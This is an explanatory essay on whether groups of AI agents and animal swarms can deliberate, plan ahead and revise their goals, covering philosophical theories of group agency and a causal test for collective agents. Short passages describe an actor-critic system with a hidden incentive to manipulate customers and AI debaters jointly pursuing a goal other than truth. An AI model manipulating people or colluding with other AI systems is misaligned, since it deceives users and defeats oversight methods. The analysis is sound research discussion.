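# Can groups of interacting AI agents show foresight and revise their goals?

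## What do foresight and goal revision mean for a group of AI agents?

A multi-agent system is a computer system whose components each choose their own actions and affect what the others do. The components may be cheap robots that signal to their neighbours, or copies of a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to write prose and computer code. A *group* is any set of interacting AI components considered together, however it is organised. Some groups already build software for weeks with little supervision. This shows that they are capable, but not whether the group itself looks ahead or could discover that it is pursuing the wrong goal and change it.

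### Swarms, orchestrated teams and flat teams

A *swarm* is a group of many similar units that follow local rules, with no member directing the whole. *Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) reports the textbook case, a swarm of 1,024 robots called Kilobots that arranged itself into two-dimensional shapes. Each robot carries a simple set of rules and an image of the shape to form, according to Scientific American's *1,000-Robot Swarm Created by Researchers*. The Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* describes a computer scientist sending the command for a sea star to all the robots at once by infrared light. The robots then blink at one another and gradually shuffle into a five-pointed star.

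Groups of language models differ from this because each member can do a fair amount of thinking alone. A *language-model agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to work on a task. Many teams have an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the task among the others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a team, which runs on the company's Claude models. A lead agent reads the user's question, works out a strategy and saves its plan to a memory store, because the system cuts off the agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The lead agent then creates subagents, which search in parallel and report back. In the 2025 version, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them while they worked.

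A flat team has no orchestrator. Its members coordinate through *shared memory*, a record that they can read and write, such as a message board or a common file store. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a flat team that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran in early 2026. Its 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a common folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced one of them to pick another. Otherwise each agent chose its own work, usually the next most obvious problem. After nearly 2,000 sessions and almost $20,000, the team had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel.

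The press uses "swarm" more loosely. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, applies the word to any AIs that work together towards a shared goal, including the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. Those agents were not a swarm in the narrower sense, because they were language-model agents that wrote messages to each other. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes robots like Kilobots from language-model agents, which can give each other reasons.

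### Four capacities and how to test for them

A finished compiler looks much the same whether somebody planned it or 16 agents each fixed whichever bug they found first, so the output alone is poor evidence of planning. An observer learns more by changing one thing in the group's situation and watching what happens.

*Deliberation* is reaching a decision by weighing reasons, so that better reasons would have changed the outcome. Researchers can test for it by rerunning a decision with stronger arguments for the losing option, while keeping the number of members on each side, the speaking order and the confidence members express the same. A deliberating group should sometimes switch. A second test keeps the original arguments and adds members to the losing side who bring no new information. A group that switches when members are added but not when the arguments improve is voting, even if its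 members discuss the options at length.

*Foresight* is choosing present actions by comparing predictions of their later consequences, and long-term planning is foresight over many steps. To test a group for foresight, an observer sets up two situations that differ only in a distant consequence, gives the group some way to learn about the difference, and compares its first move in each. If the first moves are the same, the group is not planning that far ahead. If they differ, the observer can delay the consequence further until they become the same, which gives a rough measure of how far ahead the group plans.

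Half of this test already exists for single agents. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs "myopic traps" in a task where an agent moves step by step through a graph towards an answer. A first step is a trap if its immediate score is among the best but it leads somewhere much worse than an alternative does, such as a region from which the agent can no longer reach the answer. An agent could avoid a trap once by luck, or because it habitually distrusts attractive options. A twin case, in which the same attractive step leads somewhere good, would rule out these explanations. An agent that plans would take the step in the twin case after refusing it in the trap.

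An agent can have access to predictions and still lack foresight. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave language-model agents a simulator that they could consult before acting. Many seldom used it, even when it would have helped, and the larger or more capable models used it less. Agents that did use it often produced a single future, or overrode the simulation with their own confident reasoning. A single forecast does not meet the definition of foresight above, which requires a comparison.

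Running a business adds a difficulty, because today's decisions affect both the money an agent has left and the evidence it sees later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) therefore distinguishes between noticing a delayed consequence, attributing it to one's own earlier decision, and acting on it. In a group, different members may do each of these. One agent may notice falling sales while the agent that set the price is never told, so the group fails to act on the consequence of its own decision even though no member reasoned badly.

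*Value representation* means that the group holds, somewhere in its members or records, a standard for ranking outcomes, including outcomes that nobody listed in advance. A Kilobot's image of a star is a goal without such a standard, because it gives the robot no way to rank a star above a letter K. Researchers can test a group for values by giving it trade-offs that its instructions don't cover and checking whether its early choices predict its later ones. They can then edit whatever seems to represent the value, such as a line about privacy in a shared file. If the line represents a value, the edit should shift choices across many tasks that never mention privacy, whereas a change in only one task would mean the line was an instruction.

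*Goal revision* is a change of goal made in response to reasons or evidence. A test for it compares two conditions. In one, the group receives a good reason to change its goal, such as evidence that reaching it would defeat the purpose for which someone set it. In the other, the group receives an irrelevant nudge of the same length, from the same source and at the same moment, such as a repeated slogan or the old instructions in a new order. A group capable of goal revision changes its goal only in response to the reason. A group that changes its goal in both conditions is suggestible, and one that changes it in neither is inflexible. *Goal drift* is a change in the goal a system pursues that nobody decided on and no reason supports, so a change only in response to the nudge is an example of it.

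This test is the hardest of the four to run cleanly. Somebody has to judge what counts as a good reason, and any blind spots the observer shares with the designer will affect that judgment. The observer also has to distinguish a change of goal from a change of means. For example, when one of Carlini's agents switched from one bug to another, its goal was still to build the compiler.

### Where a capacity lies

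When a group passes one of these tests, its success may come from a single member, from the interaction among members, or from the designer who fixed the rules. The designer's role is clearest in the Kilobots, where the swarm's goal changes from a star to a K because a person sends a new command. National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* reports the hope that later robots will behave like fire ants, which form a bridge at the water's edge without being given a picture of one. Rubenstein called that "a whole other level of intelligence" and said roboticists did not yet understand how to build it.

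The compiler is a more mixed case. Carlini set no process for managing high-level goals, so the team may deserve some credit for carrying a long project through. But he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that let the agents see whether they were making progress, and he warns that with a faulty test Claude will solve the wrong problem. The team got stuck on the Linux kernel because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini, not the agents, got the project moving again by writing a new test harness that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the team's compiler, so that different agents hit different bugs.

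Experiments can separate these contributions by holding some parts of a system fixed and varying the rest. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an information layer (data and tools), an agent layer (the model and its role prompts) and a coordination layer (who may message whom, who decides, how outputs combine and when work stops). If two systems have the same tools, token budget and model, a difference in their results comes from coordination. But a designer usually writes the coordination layer, so a good result from coordination does not show that the agents organised anything themselves.

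He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, go further and measure what interaction adds. They compare the group with a set of agents that work alone and together use as many tokens as the group. If a lone agent answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* such agents gets it right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1 and six agents, that chance is about 0.47. No method of picking one of the six answers, such as a vote or a skilled judge, can do better. A group that exceeds this limit must have produced correct answers through what its members exchanged.

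In the HiddenBench benchmark, each of four agents held some of the decisive facts, while the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. Groups whose members forwarded their private facts were right 96% of the time, against a ceiling of 65%. Two rounds of debate, at a higher cost, reached 69%, just under its ceiling of 70%, because members passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts and their readers adopted them. Interaction therefore helped the fact-forwarding groups, but its contribution was modest. It got the facts to where an agent could use them, and a single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%. The tasks were also one-off decisions with no distant consequences to weigh.

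The same researchers also let the members organise themselves. Each agent could read one message or give that allowance to another member. With one 27-billion-parameter model, about a third of the runs produced a hub, a member with enough allowances to read everything, and accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% in groups that could not transfer allowances. The five other models each formed hubs in at most 5% of runs. When the researchers appointed a hub themselves, accuracy reached 86% at about half the cost. This experiment involves all three places: the researchers made transfers possible, the members created the hub together, and the hub then answered much as one agent with every fact would.

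Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for the contribution of interaction in the pattern of behaviour over time. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low, so if they all react alike, the total swings back and forth. One of Riedl's measures is

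S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next),

where V is the group's total error, X is one member's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The sum runs over all members. A positive S means that the state of the whole predicts its next state better than the members taken singly can account for. A negative S settles little, because members who duplicate each other make the sum too large. Groups with only the rules of the game showed strong patterns over time but little useful alignment. Agents took on stable, complementary roles when Riedl gave them personas and told them to think about what the others might do, which puts part of the credit with the author of the prompt. He claims neither human-like thought nor an advantage over a lone agent, and a group can be well integrated in this sense and still look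 only one move ahead. Whether such a group counts as a *group agent*, one whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent with its own goals, is a matter for a separate formal test.

A group is most likely to be wrongly credited with foresight when an orchestrator writes its plan. Suppose a user asks a team of agents like Anthropic's which supplier a factory should sign with. The lead agent knows that one supplier's mining licence expires in eight years, so its plan sends subagents to look for alternatives now. If the licence expired in forty years instead, the opening searches would be different, so the team passes the planning test. But the lead agent wrote the plan before any subagent existed, and it would have written the same one if the subagents had been an ordinary search program. The result is therefore evidence about a single model that can write down its plans,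 not about the group.

We could say that a team plans ahead if its lead agent does, as we might say of a company and its chief executive. That is good enough for predicting what the team will do next, until the lead agent fails or the relevant knowledge is spread across several agents. A better test would give one subagent the expiry date and another the factory's needs in twenty years' time, while the lead agent starts with neither fact. If the team's present choice still took the distant shortage into account, interaction would have contributed at least part of the foresight, though the lead agent might have gathered both facts and done the thinking alone, like the hubs on HiddenBench.

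### Intelligence without wisdom

A group could plan well and still plan for the wrong things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for this in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. In a passage that Pollock reproduces in his notes on the book, Bostrom points out that a system can meet this definition without being wise. He takes wisdom to be "the ability to get the important things approximately right". For a group, *wisdom* in this sense includes getting its choice of goals roughly right, as distinct from skill at reaching them.

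To explain why, Bostrom imagines an organisation with a very large number of efficiently coordinated knowledge workers, who can run most kinds of business, invent most kinds of technology and optimise most kinds of process, but who together get a few big questions entirely wrong. The organisation might, for example, neglect precautions against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, and so grow explosively for a short while and then collapse. It may still meet the definition of a collective superintelligence, which is based on problem-solving performance and not on whether anyone directed that performance at the questions that mattered most. Bostrom warns against combining every admirable trait into one notion of mental functioning, as if having one meant having them all.

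The example shows that a group can have collective intelligence without wisdom, but not how often this happens. Workers who can solve problems in nearly every domain could presumably analyse the risk of collapse too, but this would help only if somebody set them the problem and the answer could change what the organisation was doing. Bostrom's organisation may plan each of its businesses far ahead and yet have no way to revise its goal of growth when there is good reason to. That is a failure of goal revision, and more problem-solving power of the same kind would not obviously fix it.

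Bostrom also suspects that a loosely integrated collective could not solve some problems unless it first made itself more intelligent. These problems have many interdependencies and no steps that can be verified separately, and he suggests that some strategic thinking may be among them. The Linux kernel was a small-scale problem of roughly this kind for Carlini's 16 agents, until he found a way to split it into pieces and check each one against GCC. The question of what a group should aim for is probably harder to split up, and it has no known-good answer to compare with.

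## When does a group have goals of its own?

A group can revise its goals only if it has some. Carlini's 16 agents behaved as though they wanted a working compiler, but that goal may have belonged to each agent separately, or only to Carlini, who gave them the task. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether firms, courts and states have goals of their own. Their answers suggest different things for a researcher to look for inside a group, while a formal test from 2026 depends only on how the group responds when someone changes its situation.

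### Groups as agents in their own right

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups are themselves agents, distinct from their individual members. On their functional account, agency depends on what a thing does, not on what it is made of. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act when the two differ. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen. A robot or a firm can meet the same conditions. List treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware.

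List's reason for taking this literally comes from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors with goals, and some theorists of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing the thing really has that property, much as people believe in gravity because physical explanations depend on it. This covers only some groups, and the pedestrians on a street at a given moment aren't one of them. Workers on strike don't qualify either, because the individual workers are still the agents, even if they coordinate and share an aim. A firm with feuding managers may qualify, as long as an observer still needs the firm's goals to explain what it does.

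In List's view, meeting the three conditions makes a thing an agent, and successfully predicting its behavior by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it meets them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead counts anything as an agent if people can usefully predict its behavior by treating it as one.

List and Pettit hold that the members' attitudes determine the group's beliefs and goals, though not always question by question. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who reviewed *Group Agency* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a committee that votes on *p* and on *q*, then infers its view on "*p* and *q*" from the results. The members' own views on "*p* and *q*" play no part. List and Pettit favour procedures like this because separate majority votes on linked questions can leave a group with contradictory views, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. List notes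 that in extreme cases the group may hold a view that none of its members shares.

Tuomela objects that the group is less independent than this suggests, because its members, or at least some individuals, choose the procedure. The objection is stronger for AI groups, where a designer usually chooses the procedure before the group exists. But it doesn't show that such groups lack goals. If it did, it would also show that individual AI agents lack goals, since they are designed too. List compares the designers of AI systems to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

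Carlini's team of agents roughly meets the three conditions. The shared code and test results represent the state of the compiler, the tests specify how it should behave, and the agents act on the difference. But a group-level goal probably isn't needed to explain what happened. Each agent fixing the next obvious problem explains most of it, including the period when every agent fixed the same bug. By List's standard, the team is therefore closer to the strikers than to the firm.

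### Explaining a group through its members

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks there is no need to posit group agents, and he starts from the way people talk. The review of *From Individual to Plural Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his analysis with the sentence "We sang the anthem". It can mean that each of us sang the anthem, or that there was one singing and each of us was an agent of it. Neither reading requires a further agent called "we". *From Individual to Plural Agency* (Ludwig 2016) likewise treats shared intentions as intentions distributed across the members. *Individual and Collective Action* (Ludwig 2019) adds that a person who intends to build a boat succeeds only by being its sole builder, so "We built a boat" can be true even though none of us built one alone.

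Corporations are harder for this view, because a corporation can keep a goal for a century while its entire staff changes. Ludwig's essay *Do corporations have minds of their own?* explains this with status roles. A status role is a position, such as treasurer, with a function that people collectively accept. The person in the role carries out that function partly by acting intentionally in the role. An institution is a system of these roles, so saying that a company kept its goal means that one person after another filled the roles and acted in them.

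List and Pettit agree with Ludwig that a group contains nothing beyond its members and the relations among them. Their best case against him is a group that acts on a conclusion all its members reject. Ludwig could answer that each member intends to treat the output of the group's decision procedure as binding, and that the group's "belief" is nothing more than this. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the group-level one is worth using if it lets an observer predict what the group will do without following every member.

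Ludwig's view also allows for goal revision, which would happen when a group's members, for good reasons, changed what they intended to do in their roles. This is hard to check in people, but researchers can read the messages of language-model agents, edit their instructions and run them again.

In *Shared Agency* (2014), Michael Bratman, another philosopher, explains shared intention in terms of each person's plans. When two people paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it, not just that he or she puts some paint on it. Each also intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through subplans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the whole house red, the other plans to paint it blue, and neither will compromise, they don't share an intention, even though both intend to paint the house together. People who do share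 the intention may still have different reasons for painting the house.

This standard is demanding, but it is useful for long projects, where people settle the details later and have to keep adjusting to each other. Bratman means it for small groups. In a review, he describes Ludwig's second volume, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, as an attempt to connect joint activities like house painting with the agency of mobs, corporations and nation states.

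Carlini's agents seem to fall short of Bratman's standard. Their subplans meshed mostly because of the version-control software, and when their work collided on the kernel, none of them resolved the collisions. Agents that shared a plan in Bratman's sense would have treated the collisions as a shared problem and divided the work differently.

### A test based on prediction

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as an agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. This criterion does not depend on the members' intentions. It is close to Dennett's, but defines correct prediction mathematically.

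Their method begins with a detailed causal model of the group, which includes each member's decision, the chance events and the outcomes. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. A decision's mechanism is the member's policy, which determines what the member does given what it observes. A policy can depend on other mechanisms. For example, a trader who learns of a new tax may adopt a new policy.

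An agent, in this framework, is a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response* as their standard of rationality. In a context *c*, meaning a setting of all the other mechanisms, an agent adopts a policy *s* such that

*s* ∈ arg max E[*U* | *s*′, *c*],

where the maximum runs over every policy *s*′ available to it. In other words, no other policy would give it a higher expected utility. This must hold in every context, not only in the one that researchers happened to observe.

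To test whether a group is an agent, researchers compare two models:

1. They write a simpler model in which one decision-maker stands in for the group.
2. They choose a summary that turns outcomes of the detailed model into outcomes of the simple one.
3. They choose a translation that turns interventions on the detailed model, such as a change in the members' preferences, into interventions on the simple one.
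4. They intervene on the detailed model and summarise the result, then apply the translated intervention to the simple model and check that the two agree.

The simple model is a valid abstraction if the probabilities agree for every intervention that has a translation, and when nobody intervenes. If the members could settle on several different outcomes, the simple model must reproduce all of them. The group then counts as an agent if the single decision-maker in the simple model responds rationally to a utility function.

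### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues work through a case with only two members. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, a common design has an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the simplest version the actor chooses action 0 or 1. Action *a* leads to state 1 with probability *s*ₐ and otherwise to state 0. The reward then arrives with probability *r*₁ in state 1 and *r*₀ in state 0. The critic's best prediction for an action is

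*q*(*a*) = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁,

and the actor picks the action with the higher *q*.

The actor and the critic together choose as a single reward-maximiser would, although neither of them maximises reward. The critic's utility depends on how accurately it predicts the reward, not on how high the reward is. The actor maximises the reward that the critic predicts, whatever the actual reward turns out to be.

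Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.6, and reward is more likely in state 1 (0.9) than in state 0 (0.2). The critic predicts a reward probability of 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If researchers swap the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with no critic and a single agent that maximises expected reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models predict the same choices for all values of these probabilities.

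The result solves a puzzle about incentives. Applying an established method for reading incentives off a causal diagram to each part separately suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state. Yet the system as a whole does influence it, because the state determines the reward. If the state were a customer's mood, an auditor who checked the parts one at a time could miss the system's incentive to manipulate the customer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) had earlier proposed the one-agent model but gave no argument for it.

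However, the collective goal depends on the critic's accuracy. The simple model leaves the critic out, so it has no equivalent for an intervention on the critic. If somebody fixed the critic's predictions at wrong values, the actor would follow them and the system would stop maximising reward. The proof also assumes that the critic adjusts perfectly to every change, whereas a real critic has to learn and makes mistakes while learning.

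### Countries as agents

In many groups the match will be a matter of degree, and Jørgensen and colleagues measured it in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its own pollution level *q*. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *Q* is the five countries' total pollution and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. They lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a public campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by acting differently.

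The simple model has five decision-makers, one for each country, with utility functions of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested the model on 500 other interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention.

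| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. The 95.0% is less impressive than it sounds because a sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the function the researchers gave each country. A perfect match therefore exists by construction, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. The median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country following its median voter would behave like an agent with this kind of utility function, and it very nearly did.

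Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen acts as dictator and decides for the whole country. On any one draw, the country pursues the dictator's goal quite consistently, but the next dictator may have different preferences, so the country has no stable goal for the model to find. The model did worse than the baseline even though the researchers tried to help it by supplying the citizens' average for one of the parameters.

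Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It shows that a voting rule can determine whether the same 1,000 individuals behave like five agents. Its citizens are perfectly rational and its interventions all come from one fixed distribution, so it can't establish how well the method would work on a team of language-model agents.

### Groups that only look like agents

Under this test, even a rock could count as a perfectly rational agent, because every policy is optimal if the utility function gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, whose policy is the same in every context.

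This excludes things that never adapt, but it still allows goals that any behaviour would satisfy. A team that changes its policy at random each time somebody changes its budget would meet the definition, because its policy differs between contexts and every policy is optimal under a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that a constant utility function makes no real predictions. In practice, researchers must also require a utility function that some possible behaviour would violate. In the voting simulation, researchers did this by fixing the form of the countries' utility functions in advance and testing the fitted model on new interventions.

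According to a separate proposition, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, each member has an independent mechanism, meaning it keeps the same policy however the mechanisms around it change. Second, researchers can produce every setting of the simple model's mechanisms by intervening on the detailed model. Third, the summary preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends, so that different inputs remain distinct in the simple model.

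The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Researchers can produce both by intervening on the detailed model, and the members keep the same policies in both, so they react to any given input in the same way. Since the summary preserves the inputs, the group's policy in the simple model is also the same in both contexts, which makes the group at most a trivial agent. If the summary omitted details of the inputs, a group of rigid members could seem to change its policy when only those details had changed.

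A fixed policy can produce varied behaviour. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on in the cold, whereas an agent with the goal of keeping the room warm would stop if it knew about the rewiring. Robots that follow fixed local rules also keep following them when the effects of their actions change. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because they can read that the heater has changed and reconsider. Whether that counts as a new policy or as one fixed policy responding to a new input depends on how the researcher models the agent.

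Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the proposition to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other. The method relies on the debaters being opponents, and it could fail if they jointly pursued some goal other than the truth. The proposition rules out such a joint goal when its conditions hold, but it doesn't settle the question when they fail, because members that adapt to each other may still not form an agent.

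Even a group whose members have identical goals may fail the test. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the pair fails. The pair passes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1.

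Tuomela points out in his review of List and Pettit that a member of a group can ask "What should I do, given what I expect from the others?" or "What should we do as a group?", and that in some situations the answers lead to different behaviour. So putting the same goal in every agent's instructions is not enough to make an AI team pursue it as one agent would. The example of the actor and the critic shows that it is not necessary either.

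### Does a group agent deliberate or revise its goals?

Passing the test can reasonably be taken as evidence of something like thought. The simple model has to predict the group's behaviour under every intervention in the model, including in situations the group has never met. If researchers change only a distant outcome that matters to the group's utility, and this changes the best present choice, a group that passes must choose differently today, much as the test for foresight requires. If the interventions are varied enough, the group is unlikely to be relying on memorised responses, and something in it is probably comparing consequences. People also judge one another's foresight mostly by behaviour.

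However, the framework covers only the policies the members settle on, and it applies however they reached them. An actor and a critic can reach their policies through many small training updates without giving each other reasons, in which case better arguments could not have changed the outcome. The framework also does not naturally cover the learning process itself, such as when members keep changing their policies in a cycle. A team of language-model agents that is still working out what to do may never settle in the required sense.

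Goal revision is even harder to detect with this test. The countries in the simulation do change their goals. When a campaign makes citizens less keen on pollution, the country's utility function changes and the model predicts the new behaviour. But the model represents a campaign only by how much it shifts each citizen's preference. A campaign with sound evidence about lung disease could lower *a* by the same amount as a campaign of catchy slogans, and the country's goal would then change in the same way, even though the first would be goal revision and the second might be goal drift. To distinguish them, researchers would have to model reasons and irrelevant nudges as different interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss applying their framework to language-model agents but report no experiment on them.

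So a pass is fair evidence of foresight if the interventions changed distant outcomes, but weak evidence of deliberation or goal revision whatever they changed. List similarly distinguishes an intentional agent, which acts on its beliefs and goals, from a moral agent, which can also judge whether its choices are right and respond to that judgement. Many animals are intentional agents, but nobody can change their behaviour by giving them moral reasons. Well-organised corporations can be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge their actions with reasons. Through compliance departments and ethics committees, those reasons can affect what the company does.

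A corporation may be conversable only because it contains people who are, but List argues that this doesn't matter as long as the corporation as a whole responds to reasons. If he is right, a team of AI agents could be conversable even if only one member considered objections, provided the others acted on its conclusions.

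## What can swarms of simple units do without planning?

When a honeybee colony splits, the departing swarm has a few days to find a new home, and no bee directs the search. The swarm is good at choosing the best site available, although most of its members never visit any of the candidates. Ants also find short routes and carry large loads around obstacles without a leader. Some of these swarms do so well that an observer could easily credit them with planning.

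### How honeybees choose a nest

In spring, several thousand worker honeybees leave the hive with their queen and cluster nearby, while a few hundred of the oldest bees scout for a new nest site. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and does a waggle dance that shows other bees where it is. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* explains that scouts dance more intensely for sites they judge to be better, and that most bees who visit any site visit only one. The swarm can therefore compare sites even though hardly any bee does, because better sites gain supporters faster.

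Scouts also stop dancing for a site after a while, even if nobody opposes them, and soon afterwards they stop visiting it. A mediocre site therefore can't win just because scouts happened to find it first.

Scouts also interfere with each other. A scout may butt her head against a dancer and give a short vibration called a stop signal, and a dancer who receives enough of these usually stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied which scouts sent these signals to which dancers. They took two swarms to an island with no natural nesting cavities, offered each two identical boxes, and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and the scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts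 of their own.

The decision ends when enough scouts, a quorum, support one site. Some of them then start making a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Once the piping began, the scouts stopped dancers of both colours about equally, which probably helps get everyone back to the cluster before it takes off.

The stop signals matter most when two sites are equally good. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015), which adapts the bees' method for artificial agents, gives equations that show why. Let *x* and *y* be the shares of scouts committed to each site and *u* the share committed to neither. Then

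change in *x* = *fu* + *rux* − *ax* − *sxy*,

where *f* is the rate at which scouts find the site by themselves, *r* the rate of recruitment, *a* the rate at which scouts abandon the site and *s* the rate of stop signals. The equation for *y* is the same with *x* and *y* swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in (*x* − *y*) = (*ru* − *a*)(*x* − *y*),

so a small lead grows only if *ru* is greater than *a*. When the two camps are equal and steady, the first equation gives *ru* − *a* = *sx* − *fu*/*x*. Without stop signals this is negative, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays split. If recruitment is strong enough, a sufficiently large *s* makes it positive, and one site wins.

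Stop signals remove the same number of bees from each camp, as given by the term *sxy*, and return them to the uncommitted pool. The larger camp then recruits more of them, so the signals favour it indirectly. In Seeley and colleagues' model, the swarm picks at random between equal sites once stop signals pass a threshold, and it picks the better site if the difference in quality is large enough.

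Some of this resembles deliberation. If researchers improved the losing box, its scouts would dance harder and the swarm would probably choose it, so a better reason would have changed the outcome. Seeley and colleagues also note that the process closely matches models of the brain in which populations of neurons accumulate evidence for rival options and inhibit each other until one population crosses a threshold. If a person can deliberate without their individual neurons understanding the options, a swarm can probably do so without its individual bees understanding them.

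However, a stop signal is not a counterargument. The boxes in the experiment were identical, so the scouts were not stopping each other because they had found something wrong with the other box. The equations also treat a camp the same way whether it grew because its site was good or because a researcher added bees to it. And the only reason the swarm can consider is the quality of a cavity as a scout perceives it. If a farmer were about to fell the tree, no bee could tell the others. The swarm weighs evidence about which site is best, using criteria that evolution has already fixed.

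### Ant colony optimisation

Bees choose among sites that scouts have already found. Ants can also improve on what they find, because many species mark their routes with pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Marco Dorigo turned this into a search method called *ant colony optimisation*. Simulated ants build routes through a network, and those that find shorter routes leave more pheromone for the next ants to follow.

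The first of its two formulas gives the probability that an ant takes path *i*:

*p*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ^*α* *η*ᵢ^*β* / Σⱼ *τ*ⱼ^*α* *η*ⱼ^*β*

Here *τ*ᵢ is the pheromone on the path, and *η*ᵢ is how attractive the path looks by itself, usually 1 divided by its length. The exponents *α* and *β* set how much each of these counts, and the sum runs over all the paths open to the ant. The second formula updates the pheromone after each round:

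*τ*ᵢ ← (1 − *ρ*)*τ*ᵢ + Σₖ *Q*/*L*ₖ

A fraction *ρ* of the old pheromone evaporates. Then each ant *k* that used the path adds *Q*/*L*ₖ, where *L*ₖ is the length of its whole route and *Q* is a constant.

Suppose 20 ants have two routes to food, of length 1 and length 2, and each route starts with 10 units of pheromone. Setting *β* to 0 shows what the pheromone can do alone, because the ants then can't see which route is shorter. The other parameters are *α* = 1, *Q* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. The table assumes that the ants divide exactly according to the probabilities.

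| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Pheromone at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Ants in round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Left after evaporation | 5 | 5 |
| Added by the ants | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × ½ = 5 |
| Pheromone after round 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Ants in round 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Left after evaporation | 7.5 | 5 |
| Added by the ants | 12 × 1 = 12 | 8 × ½ = 4 |
| Pheromone after round 2 | 19.5 | 9 |

The probability of taking the short route rises from 50% to 60% after the first round and 68% after the second, and it approaches 100% if the rounds continue. Without evaporation, it would have reached only 57% after the first round, because all of the original pheromone would have remained. In practice the ants choose at random, so a small colony can get stuck on the long route if too many ants happen to take it early on.

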